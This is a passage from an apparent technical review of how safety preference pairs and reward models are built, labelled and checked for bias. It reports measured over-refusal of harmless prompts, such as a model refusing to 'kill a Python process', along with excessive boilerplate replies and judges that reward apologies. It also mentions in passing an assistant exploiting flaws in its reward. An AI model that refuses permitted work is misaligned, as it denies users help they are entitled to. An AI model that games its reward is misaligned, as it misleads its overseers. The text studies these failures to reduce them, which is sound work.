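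Meta also reports, without giving figures, that DPO pairs worked particularly well when the two responses were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space, meaning that the vectors representing them had a similarity close to zero. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' comparison of response sources, in which pairs that were very easy to tell apart gave poor results. Both findings could be right if the responses in Meta's pairs differed mainly in whether they complied, while those in Wang and colleagues' pairs differed mainly in style.

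A stricter way to write borderline prompts is to start from a harmful one and change only the harmful part. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request, then rewrite the request with as few changes as possible. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it "legally and securely". They checked each rewrite by sending it back to GPT-4o, and tried again if the model refused.

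They compared 248 of these matched prompts with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general training set. They combined each group of harmless examples with the same harmful requests and refusals. The table shows the results for imitation training on the uncensored Llama 3.

| Test | Before training | With ordinary prompts | With matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of difficult borderline prompts (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
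| Refusals of harmless prompts (JailbreakBench) | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Refusals of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Attack success (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Attack success (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

About a hundredth as many harmless prompts produced far fewer unnecessary refusals. But the refusal rates are still high, and most are well above those of the untrained model, although the paper's text says the method brings refusals below that level. More attacks also succeeded than after training on ordinary prompts. When the researchers used looser rewrites as the harmless data, refusals of ordinary conversation prompts rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, while attack success fell from 8.0% to 3.5%, so closer matches reduced over-refusal but let more attacks succeed.

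A model just trained on 22,000 helpful answers shouldn't refuse nearly every ordinary mathematics problem, so this setup may exaggerate the difference. With rule-based reinforcement learning, neither version refused any mathematics problems, but matched prompts still cut refusals of difficult borderline prompts from 98.5% to 57.1%. Xue and colleagues did not train a reward model on preference pairs.

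Developers could build two preference pairs from each harmful prompt and its harmless version, with a refusal chosen for the first and a useful answer chosen for the second. Most of the prompts' wording would then appear equally often with chosen refusals and chosen answers. But the words edited in to make a prompt harmless can become a shortcut of their own. If many harmless versions contain "legally", a reward model may learn to favour compliance whenever a user adds that word.

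The GPT-4o check has a similar weakness because it discards any harmless prompt that GPT-4o wrongly refuses, and those may be the most useful prompts for training a new model. A person could review the discarded rewrites, or several models could check the rewrites and a person could review the ones they disagree on.

### How many harmless prompts to add

The table shows how the ratio changes the weights in the two-feature example after one training step of size 1, starting from 0. The last column is the refusal's lead over a harmful answer on a harmful prompt.

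| Share of harmful prompts | Weight on harmless content | Weight on refusal wording | Refusal's lead over a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

When only 20% of the prompts are harmful, the reward model at first scores the harmful answer above the refusal, because it learns to penalize refusal wording faster than harm. Training corrects this only at the fourteenth step. Real reward models have many more features, so none of these shares of harmful prompts is a recommended setting.

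Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts also doesn't guarantee that they influence the reward model equally. If the harmless prompts are so ordinary that refusing them is absurd, the model soon ranks those pairs correctly by a wide margin, and they then do little to counter the preference for refusals it has learned from harder prompts.

Meta searched for a good ratio by experiment, tracking how often the model broke the safety policy and how often it refused harmless prompts. It used a higher share of borderline examples in harder risk areas. Its 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach similar safety, because larger models were better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from borderline ones. Meta doesn't publish the ratios, and they probably wouldn't transfer to another model.

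The balance can also differ between languages. Meta found that safety training in English did not carry over readily, so it added adversarial and borderline data in each language while tracking both error rates. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA instead translated its supervised safety examples, which gave it about 45,000 in English and 15,000 in each of six other languages. It translated each example back into English and dropped those whose similarity to the original was below 0.8, which removed 10–15%. This catches garbled text, but a borderline prompt can still score above 0.8 when the translation has lost the one detail that made it harmless.

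Ordinary helpfulness pairs are an easy source of harmless prompts, but their labels can contradict those of the safety pairs, because someone who judges only helpfulness may prefer the more detailed of two dangerous answers. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) trained the Mistral base model on several combinations of pairs. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness of written answers |
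|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness pairs | 10.99 | 62.94 |
| DPO on safety pairs | 4.34 | 96.91 |
| DPO on both, simply combined | 14.71 | 39.71 |
| The paper's method, BFPO | 13.33 | 95.24 |

Training on safety pairs as well as helpfulness pairs made the model more helpful but *less* safe than training on helpfulness pairs alone. BFPO avoids this by setting a target for how far the more helpful response should lead, based on which responses are safe. In its basic form, the target is 1.5 if only the more helpful response is safe, 1 if both are safe, 0 if neither is, and −0.5 if only the less helpful one is safe. An unsafe response therefore can't get a positive target just by being more detailed.

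However, the labels account for only part of the improvement. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss, scored 89.76 for harmlessness without BFPO's adjusted targets. A ratio that works with one training method may fail with another.

### Measured over-refusal

XSTest found crude failures in early chat models. One of its safe prompts is a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Llama 2 refused, saying it could not help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

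Recent models do much better on this test. *ACTR* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B refuses 4.4% of the 250 safe prompts and Gemma4-12B 4.8%, or 11 and 12 prompts. But even with good data, further safety training can raise these rates sharply, depending on which neurons it changes. They rose to 52.0% and 46.8% when the training changed only randomly chosen neurons, but were 6.4% and 4.8% when it changed neurons selected by the paper's method.

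In a broader audit, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (May 2026), Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models on four benchmarks, with two language models as judges. One benchmark, OR-Bench, has thousands of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and a set of toxic prompts. These are some of the OR-Bench results.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
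| Llama 2 7B | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all the models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Airavata did badly on both, while Qwen 2.5 did well on both. A high rate of over-refusal is therefore neither necessary for safety nor enough to ensure it. Changing a single model's data may still involve a trade-off between the two, as it did for Xue and colleagues.

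The audit's XSTest figures are less reliable. The audit reports that Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.44% of the safe prompts, which would be 1.1 prompts out of 250. All the reported rates give whole numbers of prompts out of 450, so the denominator seems to include the unsafe prompts as well as the safe ones. If so, Llama 2 7B refused 17.6% of the safe prompts, not the reported 9.8%.

Over-refusal also varied with the demographic group a prompt was about. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about demographic groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. Llama 3 8B refused a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. Chehbouni and colleagues found a similar effect of identity terms in models trained on Anthropic's data. Pair builders can counter this effect by adding harmless prompts about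 each group and preferring a normal reply over a refusal.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect people with disabilities less well than racial and religious groups, but the evidence they describe is mixed. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model. Llama 3.1 8B's rate, however, was highest for prompts about women, and DeepSeek-R1 7B's for prompts about Jewish people. Both of these rates were below 1%.

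The judges also disagreed about harm. One rated 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to toxic ToxiGen prompts as unsafe, and the other rated 1.12% as unsafe. That gap is larger than any difference between the groups for that model. The judges' over-refusal rates were almost perfectly correlated across models (r = 0.99), so the findings about unnecessary refusals deserve more confidence. The audit covers only open models and English prompts.

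### Between refusing and complying

Some requests call for a partial answer. A question about how a pesticide poisons people could come from a worried parent or from someone planning a murder, so a partial answer might describe the symptoms and emergency treatment but leave out doses. If every pair compares a full answer with a refusal, the reward model doesn't learn how to rank a partial answer against either one.

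OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) distinguishes hard refusals, soft refusals and compliance, and lists the features a good response of each type should have. A hard refusal must state that the assistant can't comply, while in a soft refusal this is desirable but not required. Threats and insults are unacceptable in both. References to the safety policy are undesirable in all three types. With rules like these, developers can build pairs that compare two refusals by tone.

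OpenAI later moved away from training models only to decide whether to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe output according to its severity and gives credit for direct help and for indirect help, such as a safe alternative. In controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3, models trained this way were more helpful, and their remaining safety failures were less severe. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

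Other papers disagree about what should replace a plain refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to look for harmless interpretations of an ambiguous request before it answers. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) grades a reply as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core information. The partial answer about the pesticide could therefore count as a refusal, though OpenAI's reward might score it highly.

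The right label for a preference pair depends on the prompt. If a full answer would include dangerous details, a partial answer that omits them should rank above both the full answer and a bare refusal. If the request is plainly harmless, the full answer should rank above the partial one. A reward model trained only on the first kind of comparison would learn to favour guarded, incomplete answers to harmless requests too.

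In *Nemotron 3 Super*, a classifier assigns each prompt a type of reply before a response is generated. The types include offering support, refusing with a brief explanation, and answering the harmless part of a request while ignoring the rest. NVIDIA uses this step for supervised examples, but it could also decide which response wins a pair. Any classifier mistake would then become a wrong label, and mistakes are most likely on the ambiguous prompts that the extra category is meant to handle.

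## Labelling the pairs and deciding which to keep

Suppose a labeller compares three replies to the question about how a pesticide poisons people. The labeller may choose the full answer if asked for the most helpful reply, the refusal if asked for the safest, and the partial answer if asked for the best overall. The wording of the task therefore affects what a reward model learns from the same replies. Safety datasets use four main kinds of label.

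| Label | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One overall human choice | Which response a person prefers, all things considered | How much safety counted in the choice |
| Separate helpfulness and harmlessness choices | Which response is more useful and which is less harmful | Whether either response is safe |
| A judge's probability | How strongly a model favours each response | Any harm the judge consistently overlooks |
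| A safe or unsafe mark on each response | Whether each response is acceptable by itself | Which of two safe or two unsafe responses is better |

Many datasets record more than one of these.

### One choice or two

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) split the overall choice into separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. Workers first marked each response safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt by helpfulness and, independently, by harmlessness. Workers agreed with one another more often on the separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall choice (61.7%).

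*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger dataset that the same research group released later. It has 265,000 answers with safety labels and 166,800 pairs with preference labels. The safety labels also give the type of harm, from a list of 19, and one of three severity levels.

In one published pair, a user wants to break into a government database and steal classified information. Both answers help.

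| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Describes one method at length | Names several methods briefly |
| Safety mark | Unsafe, severe harm | Unsafe, severe harm |
| Helpfulness choice | Preferred | Not preferred |
| Harmlessness choice | Not preferred | Preferred |

A reward model for helpfulness learns to score A higher, and one for harmlessness learns to score B higher. If workers instead made a single overall choice, each label would depend on the worker's priorities. If 60% of workers put safety first, the fitted model would score B higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, a gap that reflects the mix of workers more than the amount of harm.

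The two choices aren't always independent. In another published pair, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One reply gives instructions, and the other warns against bribery and suggests consulting a lawyer. The second is labelled both more helpful and less harmful. This is a reasonable view of what would help the user, but it means the helpfulness label already includes some judgement about harm.

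Ji and colleagues trained three Llama-based models on each kind of label. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained model won against its untrained version.

| Model | Helpfulness, one choice | Helpfulness, separate choices | Harmlessness, one choice | Harmlessness, separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
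| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

The models with separate labels did better in all six comparisons, but the labels may not be the only reason. These models also used a different training method, Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit.

GPT-4 suggested labels for this dataset and gave reasons, and workers then made the decisions. GPT-4 also inspected 20% of the finished labels, and a batch went on to human inspectors if at least 80% of its sample passed. GPT-4 and the workers agreed 82.3% of the time, but they might have agreed less often if the workers hadn't seen its suggestions. A mistake that GPT-4 makes consistently could enter the dataset as a suggestion and then pass its inspection.

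### Safety marks give the score a zero point

Dai and colleagues use the safety marks to give Bradley-Terry scores the zero point they normally lack. They train a *cost model*, which works like a reward model but gives higher scores c to more harmful responses. Its loss for a pair has three parts:

loss = −log σ(c_more − c_less) − log σ(s_more · c_more) − log σ(s_less · c_less)

The subscripts stand for the more and the less harmful response, and s is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

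Suppose the cost model scores the two hacking answers 3 and 2. The three parts of the loss are 0.31, 0.05 and 0.13, which add up to 0.49. If both scores fall by 4, to −1 and −2, the first part stays at 0.31, but the total rises to 3.75 because the model now scores both unsafe answers as safe.

The zero point also seems to match people's judgement. When Ji and colleagues had people grade answers for safety, the grades changed from unsafe to safe roughly where the cost model's score crossed zero.

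Meta added a similar term to the loss of its safety reward model for Llama 2. The share of unsafe responses that the model detected rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, but its accuracy at ranking pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, so the safety labels mainly improved where the model put the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

Developers who can't pay people to mark every response may use a safety classifier, but classifiers vary widely in how many unsafe answers they catch. On Ji and colleagues' test data, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 5% of the unsafe answers, Llama Guard 2 caught 87%, and a classifier trained on the dataset's own labels caught 94%. That last classifier was less reliable at judging severity, identifying 85% of moderate harms but 64% of severe ones and 47% of minor ones.

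### A judge's probability as the label

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues replaced the workers' harmlessness labels with a language model's. They produced each label in four steps:

1. A program draws one of 16 written principles. One of them asks which response is less harmful and tells the judge to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say.
2. The program turns the conversation, the principle and the two responses into a multiple-choice question with options A and B. Several solved examples come first.
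3. The program reads off the probabilities that the judge gives to the two options and rescales them to add up to one.
4. The preference model trains on that probability as a soft label.

This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

If the label gives response A a probability p of being better, and g is A's score minus B's, the loss is

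loss = −p·log σ(g) − (1 − p)·log σ(−g)

Each gradient step now changes the gap g in proportion to p − σ(g), which is zero when g = ln[p/(1 − p)]. This fitted gap is the same as for labels that are correct a fraction p of the time.

| Label p | Pull at the start | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | No limit |

Soft labels gave much better results than rounding each probability to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

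Having the judge reason in writing before answering made large models noticeably better at picking the right response in a test of 438 comparisons. But the written reasoning usually named the winner, so the judge then gave a probability close to 0 or 1 that no longer expressed real uncertainty. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% helped more. Without such limits, the trained assistants gave more extreme responses.

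The tighter limit keeps the fitted gap for a pair to at most 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a label of 0.99. But nearly every label becomes either 0.4 or 0.6, so an obvious choice between a refusal and dangerous instructions counts no more than a choice between two similar refusals. Running the judge several times and averaging the results would preserve more of this difference, but it would take more compute.

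The limit also shifts the balance from harmlessness toward helpfulness. If the human helpfulness labels count as certain, as in Anthropic's earlier work, each has a starting pull of 0.5, five times that of a clamped label. The harmlessness comparisons make up 57% of the pairs but would then supply only 21% of the total starting pull.

Clamping doesn't limit the reward for a whole response, because small bonuses can add up. Suppose a reward model adds 0.41 for each of five reassuring phrases, having learned each bonus from a different set of pairs. A response with all five then scores 2.05 higher than one with none, although no pair supported a gap above 0.41.

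Overtrained assistants in the project did overuse such phrases. Some replied too harshly to harmful prompts, and others added boilerplate to most replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one assistant clearly rejected the idea, then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or excessive reactions. They thought the rewritten principles, the use of many principles and the softer labels all improved the responses, but they judged this by reading samples and did not measure each effect.

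### Judges that reward an apology

A common mistake among safety judges is to reward apologies. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety prompts. In one experiment, the judges compared each response with a copy that opened with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. The rest of the copy was identical, including any harmful content, so the right verdict was always a tie.

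In a more realistic experiment, they took pairs of responses written by two different models, added the apology to every response from one model, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. They also tested whether the order of the responses mattered.

| Judge | Net preference for the apology, same response | Change in win rate from the apology | Change in win rate from being shown first |
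|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The figures are in percentage points, and a net preference of 100 would mean the judge always called the apologetic copy safer. If a tie counts as half a win, GPT-4o's +83 corresponds to an average label of 0.915. A reward model that fitted such pairs would give the apology a bonus of ln(0.915/0.085) = 2.4, more than the weight of 2 on refusal wording in the two-feature example. It would learn a smaller bonus from ordinary pairs, since the apology changed win rates much less when the responses differed in more than the apology.

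Measuring a judge's agreement with people doesn't reveal this bias, because if most safe responses in a test contain an apology, a judge can score well by looking for one. The judges matched the majority of three human labels 62–71% of the time. Larger models generally agreed with people more often but were not consistently less sensitive to apologies.

Combining judges only partly reduced the bias. The best jury had three members, two of which had opposite order biases. It was less biased than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected its verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking narrower questions instead, such as whether a response contains misinformation. Each response would then be marked separately rather than compared with another.

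All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures may not describe current models. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) also finds that biases differ between model families. When the researchers padded responses without improving them, three judges preferred the longer version, a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Swapping the order of the responses, a common remedy for position bias, made three judges significantly less accurate on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 11.1 points. These tests concerned general quality, but they suggest that developers should test a remedy on their own judge before relying on it.

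*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that models may format refusals differently from other answers, so a judge's preference for a format can become a preference for or against refusing. It adds that judges may favour responses from their own model family, which is a particular problem when a developer uses a model to label its own safety data.

Bias can also affect labels for helpfulness. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeDPO* that GPT-4 rated their safety-trained model the most helpful of all those tested. Five people who judged answers to 100 questions gave that model 0.50 for helpfulness, compared with 0.87 for the far less safe model it started from. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 counted safety as part of helpfulness, though the human judges also used somewhat different criteria from the dataset's. A developer who collected separate helpfulness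 and safety labels from such a judge might find that the two were largely the same.

### Pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses

Safety marks let developers sort their pairs. For Llama 2, Meta sorted its human-labelled safety pairs into three groups and excluded any pair in which the worker preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. The last column gives the share of test pairs that a safety reward model ranked correctly before Meta added the safety marks to its loss.

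| Group | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response safe, other unsafe | 18% | 93.0% |
| Both safe | 47% | 56.0% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.5% |

The reward model did little better than chance on 82% of the data. Some of these pairs may be nearly tied, and others may have labels that reflect one worker's taste, but Meta kept them. It trained the safety reward model on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data, and found that the helpfulness data improved accuracy, especially when both responses were safe.

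Zhang and colleagues, who built the HARM red-teaming system, kept only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Their safety reward model ranked their own test pairs less accurately when its training data included pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses. When they read some of these pairs, they found the difference in safety hard to see.

| Source | Pairs kept |
|---|---|
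| PKU-SafeRLHF, one safe and one unsafe response | 51,166 |
| Anthropic's red-team comparisons | 42,393 |
| Responses rated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, at least 3 points apart | 20,034 |
| Total | 113,593 |

The finding is hard to interpret without knowing what the test contained. If most of its pairs had one safe and one unsafe response, training on more pairs of that kind would be expected to raise the score. The filter also applied to only part of the data. Anthropic's comparisons were included unfiltered, although many of their chosen responses are harmful.

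Dropping these pairs has a cost that such a test can miss. Suppose the question about the partner's phone has four responses: a refusal with useful advice, a curt refusal, vague instructions and detailed instructions. Of the six possible pairs, the filter keeps the four that contrast a refusal with instructions. It drops the pair of two refusals and the pair of two sets of instructions.

A reward model could then fit the remaining pairs very well by scoring both refusals 2 and both sets of instructions −2. Those pairs would contain no direct evidence that useful advice improves a refusal or that detailed instructions are worse than vague ones. Once the assistant was fairly safe, the reward model's accidental preferences for length or an apology could determine which refusals the assistant learned to write.

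### Swapping pairs instead of dropping them

Kim and colleagues use the marks to relabel pairs as well as filter them. SafeDPO starts from pairs labelled only for helpfulness and applies one of three rules before DPO.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keeps the label |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps the label |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discards the pair |

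Pairs with two safe responses stay in the dataset, labelled by helpfulness, so a refusal with useful advice can be preferred to a curt one. The rules still give no training signal about how severe an unsafe response is. Kim and colleagues justify this with a proof that the ideal policy never gives an unsafe response, so the order of two unsafe responses doesn't matter. But attacks on real models can succeed, and then it matters how dangerous the answer is.

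The table compares SafeDPO with other ways of using the same 27,000 training pairs. It shows results on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

| Training | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, without pairs that prefer an unsafe response | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
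| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing the pairs that preferred an unsafe response helped only a little. Those pairs include some where a safe response lost to a more helpful unsafe one, and reversing them would have supplied direct evidence against harmful help. SafeDPO reverses them, and can also require a larger gap between the two responses whenever one is safe and the other unsafe. The reversals seem to matter more than the larger gap, because in a separate test SafeDPO was already very safe without it.

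SafeDPO also refused about three times as many safe prompts as the model trained on harmlessness labels. Kim and colleagues attribute this to SafeDPO's strict ban on unsafe responses, but wrong marks might also contribute. If labellers wrongly marked 5% of safe responses as unsafe, 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of pairs with two safe responses would have a wrong mark on only the more helpful response. SafeDPO would swap these pairs and teach the assistant to prefer the less helpful response. On borderline prompts, where labellers are more likely to make this mistake, that response could easily be an over-refusal.

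### Keeping only clear differences

Some developers drop any pair whose scores are close, regardless of their safety labels. In HARM's AI-rated data, the scores must differ by at least 3 on a five-point scale, so one response must score 4 or 5 and the other 1 or 2. DeepSeek used a lower threshold for helpfulness pairs when it trained its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), another DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order. The developers averaged the verdicts and kept 66,000 pairs with a score difference above 1. They also kept chosen and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset.

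Randomizing the order of the two responses reduces position bias on average but doesn't remove it from every pair. With four independent draws, the two orders appear equally often for only 37.5% of pairs, and 12.5% of pairs have the same order all four times. Showing each order exactly twice would balance every pair without adding comparisons.

A threshold on preference strength removes many pairs with unreliable labels. Meta's workers recorded how strongly they preferred the response they chose. The final safety reward model ranked the responses the same way in 94.3% of safety pairs where workers rated one "significantly better", but in only 55.3% of those where they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. As the assistant improved, close comparisons became more common, so a fixed threshold would have discarded a growing share of each new batch.

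Thresholds can also strengthen a judge's bias. Suppose one response is truly 1.5 points better than the other, the judge adds 1 point for an apology, and the developers keep only pairs whose scores differ by more than 1 point. They would keep the pair if only the better response apologizes (a gap of 2.5) but drop it if only the worse one does (a gap of 0.5), which makes apologies more common among the preferred responses.

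| Which response apologises | Gap the judge reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The better one | 2.5 | Kept, with the apology on the chosen side |
| The worse one | 0.5 | Dropped, although the label is right |

The dropped pair would have taught the reward model that the better response doesn't have to include an apology. Developers can look for this effect by comparing how often apologies appear in the chosen and rejected responses before and after filtering.

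Meta kept close pairs and tried requiring a larger score gap between the two responses when the worker's preference was stronger. This improved the helpfulness reward model on clear comparisons, but the larger of the two gap settings made it slightly worse on the closest ones.

### Many pairs from one prompt

Datasets often contain more pairs than independent judgements. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses for each prompt and paired every response with every other. This gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs for k responses, or 3 pairs for three responses and 15 for six.

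These 15 pairs come from only six responses. Each response appears in five pairs, so one wrong safety mark can affect all five. Doubling a prompt's responses from three to six also gives it five times as many pairs. If every pair has equal weight, prompts with more responses dominate training.

Filtering can make the repetition worse. If three of six responses are safe, nine pairs have one safe and one unsafe response. If five are safe, there are only five such pairs, and all of them reject the same response. Any odd phrase in that response then appears as rejected text five times in the reward model's training data. Developers can reduce this effect by dividing each pair's weight by the number of pairs from its prompt, or by limiting how often a response may appear.

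### Training on single responses

DeepSeek trained R1's safety reward model to distinguish safe from unsafe responses one at a time, rather than in pairs. The training dataset had 106,000 prompts with model-generated responses, each labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

This approach doesn't need two contrasting responses to a prompt, so developers can still train on a prompt that a model always answers harmfully. The scores also have a natural boundary between safe and unsafe. But every response within a class has the same target, as if the developers had dropped all comparisons between two safe or two unsafe responses.

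Training on single responses also lets the reward model use the topic as a shortcut. If 90% of the responses to questions about weapons are unsafe, the model can lower its loss by scoring anything about weapons as unsafe. In a pair, both responses answer the same prompt, so a penalty for the topic lowers both scores equally and cancels out. With single responses, developers need safe and unsafe examples for each topic, including useful answers to borderline prompts.

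In R1's reinforcement learning, each general prompt belonged to either the safety dataset or the helpfulness dataset, and only the matching reward model scored the response. A refusal with useful advice therefore received no helpfulness reward on a safety prompt. The safety model read the assistant's written reasoning and its final answer, while the helpfulness model read only the final answer. Both reward models were used only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training on preference-based rewards could lead the assistant to exploit flaws in those rewards.

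Dai and colleagues tested a similar choice by replacing their cost model, which learns from both comparisons and safety marks, with the scores of an ordinary safety classifier. The resulting assistant improved much less in harmlessness, so the comparisons seem to have added something the marks alone did not.

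## Testing the finished dataset and its reward model for bias

A finished dataset can have a bias that no single pair reveals, so developers have to look for it across the whole set. Some checks need only the pairs and take minutes. Others need a trained reward model and show whether the model uses a pattern in the data.

### Counts and one-feature rules

The simplest check is to count pairs by harm category, by where the prompt came from, and by which model wrote each response. The counts are most useful in combination, because a category with many pairs may have only a few dozen distinct prompts, all from one attacker model.

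The next check measures how well a rule based on a single feature predicts the labels. The table gives invented results for 1,000 pairs, with each rule scored only on the pairs where it can pick a winner.

| Rule | Pairs where it applies | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the refusal | 700 | 630 | 90% |
| Pick the longer response | 950 | 513 | 54% |
| Pick the response from model A | 600 | 330 | 55% |

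In the other 300 pairs, either both responses refuse or neither does, so the refusal rule picks at random and gets 150 right on average. Its accuracy over the whole dataset is (630 + 150) / 1,000 = 78%.

A rule that scores 90% doesn't prove there is a fault, because refusing is usually the right response to red-team prompts. Splitting the 700 pairs by prompt type is more informative.

| Prompt | Pairs with exactly one refusal | Refusal chosen |
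|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 600 | 590 |
| Harmless | 100 | 40 |

The refusal nearly always wins on harmful prompts, as it should. But there are only 100 pairs with harmless prompts, and the refusal won in 40 of them. Someone should read those 40, since the labels may be wrong or the losing answers may have had some other defect.

### How a balanced test exposes the shortcut

Suppose a reward model trained on this data learns only to prefer refusals. The refusal bonus that best fits the data is ln(630/70) = 2.2. Suppose another reward model, trained differently, also learns something about harm and usefulness.

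The two models could easily both score 78% on 1,000 new pairs from the same pipeline. The refusal-only model might correctly rank 630 of the 700 pairs with one refusal and, by guessing, 150 of the other 300. The broader model might correctly rank 600 of the 700 and 180 of the 300. They tie partly because the broader model is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with a wrong label.

A balanced test with 100 pairs of each kind separates them. People have checked the labels, and a tie counts as half right.

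| Kind of pair | Refusal-only model | Broader model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, the refusal is better | 100 | 92 |
| Harmless prompt, the answer is better | 0 | 80 |
| Harmful prompt, both refuse, one more usefully | 50 | 60 |
| Harmless prompt, both answer, one more usefully | 50 | 60 |
| Total correct, of 400 | 200 (50%) | 292 (73%) |

The harmless prompts should be borderline ones, so that alarming words can't give the answer away.

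Developers should report the rows separately, because a pooled score can hide the shortcut even in a test with both kinds of prompt. For example, the safety section of RM-Bench, a public test for reward models, has 284 prompts where refusing is right and 157 that only look alarming, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). A reward model that always picked the refusal would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, but 64% overall.

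### A classifier that never sees the prompt

Single-feature rules miss combinations, such as a short response with an apology and no lists. A simple classifier trained on the two responses without the prompt can find these. If it predicts the labels well, the labels depend heavily on something other than how the response fits the request. A linear classifier over words is a good choice because its largest weights show which words to investigate. All pairs from one prompt should go into the same split, either training or test, so that the classifier can't score well by memorizing responses.

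No particular accuracy means a dataset has failed, because some separability is legitimate. Very easy separation still deserves attention, because it was associated with higher attack success when Wang and colleagues compared response sources.

Features such as refusal also have to be measured only on the replies being compared. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found refusals in about 72–73% of both chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF, and concluded that refusal alone doesn't introduce a strong bias. But Revel and colleagues had found refusals in only 4.8% of the same dataset's responses. Oprea and Bâra's sample rows and reported average lengths of around 950 characters suggest that they measured whole conversations. If so, the refusal rates would be nearly equal whatever the last replies contained, because the two sides of a pair share everything else.

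Oprea and Bâra also built a more interpretable reward model. It adds four measured features to the usual text representation, with a weight for each feature and for its interactions with the text. The table gives their best model's results on HH-RLHF.

| Input | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
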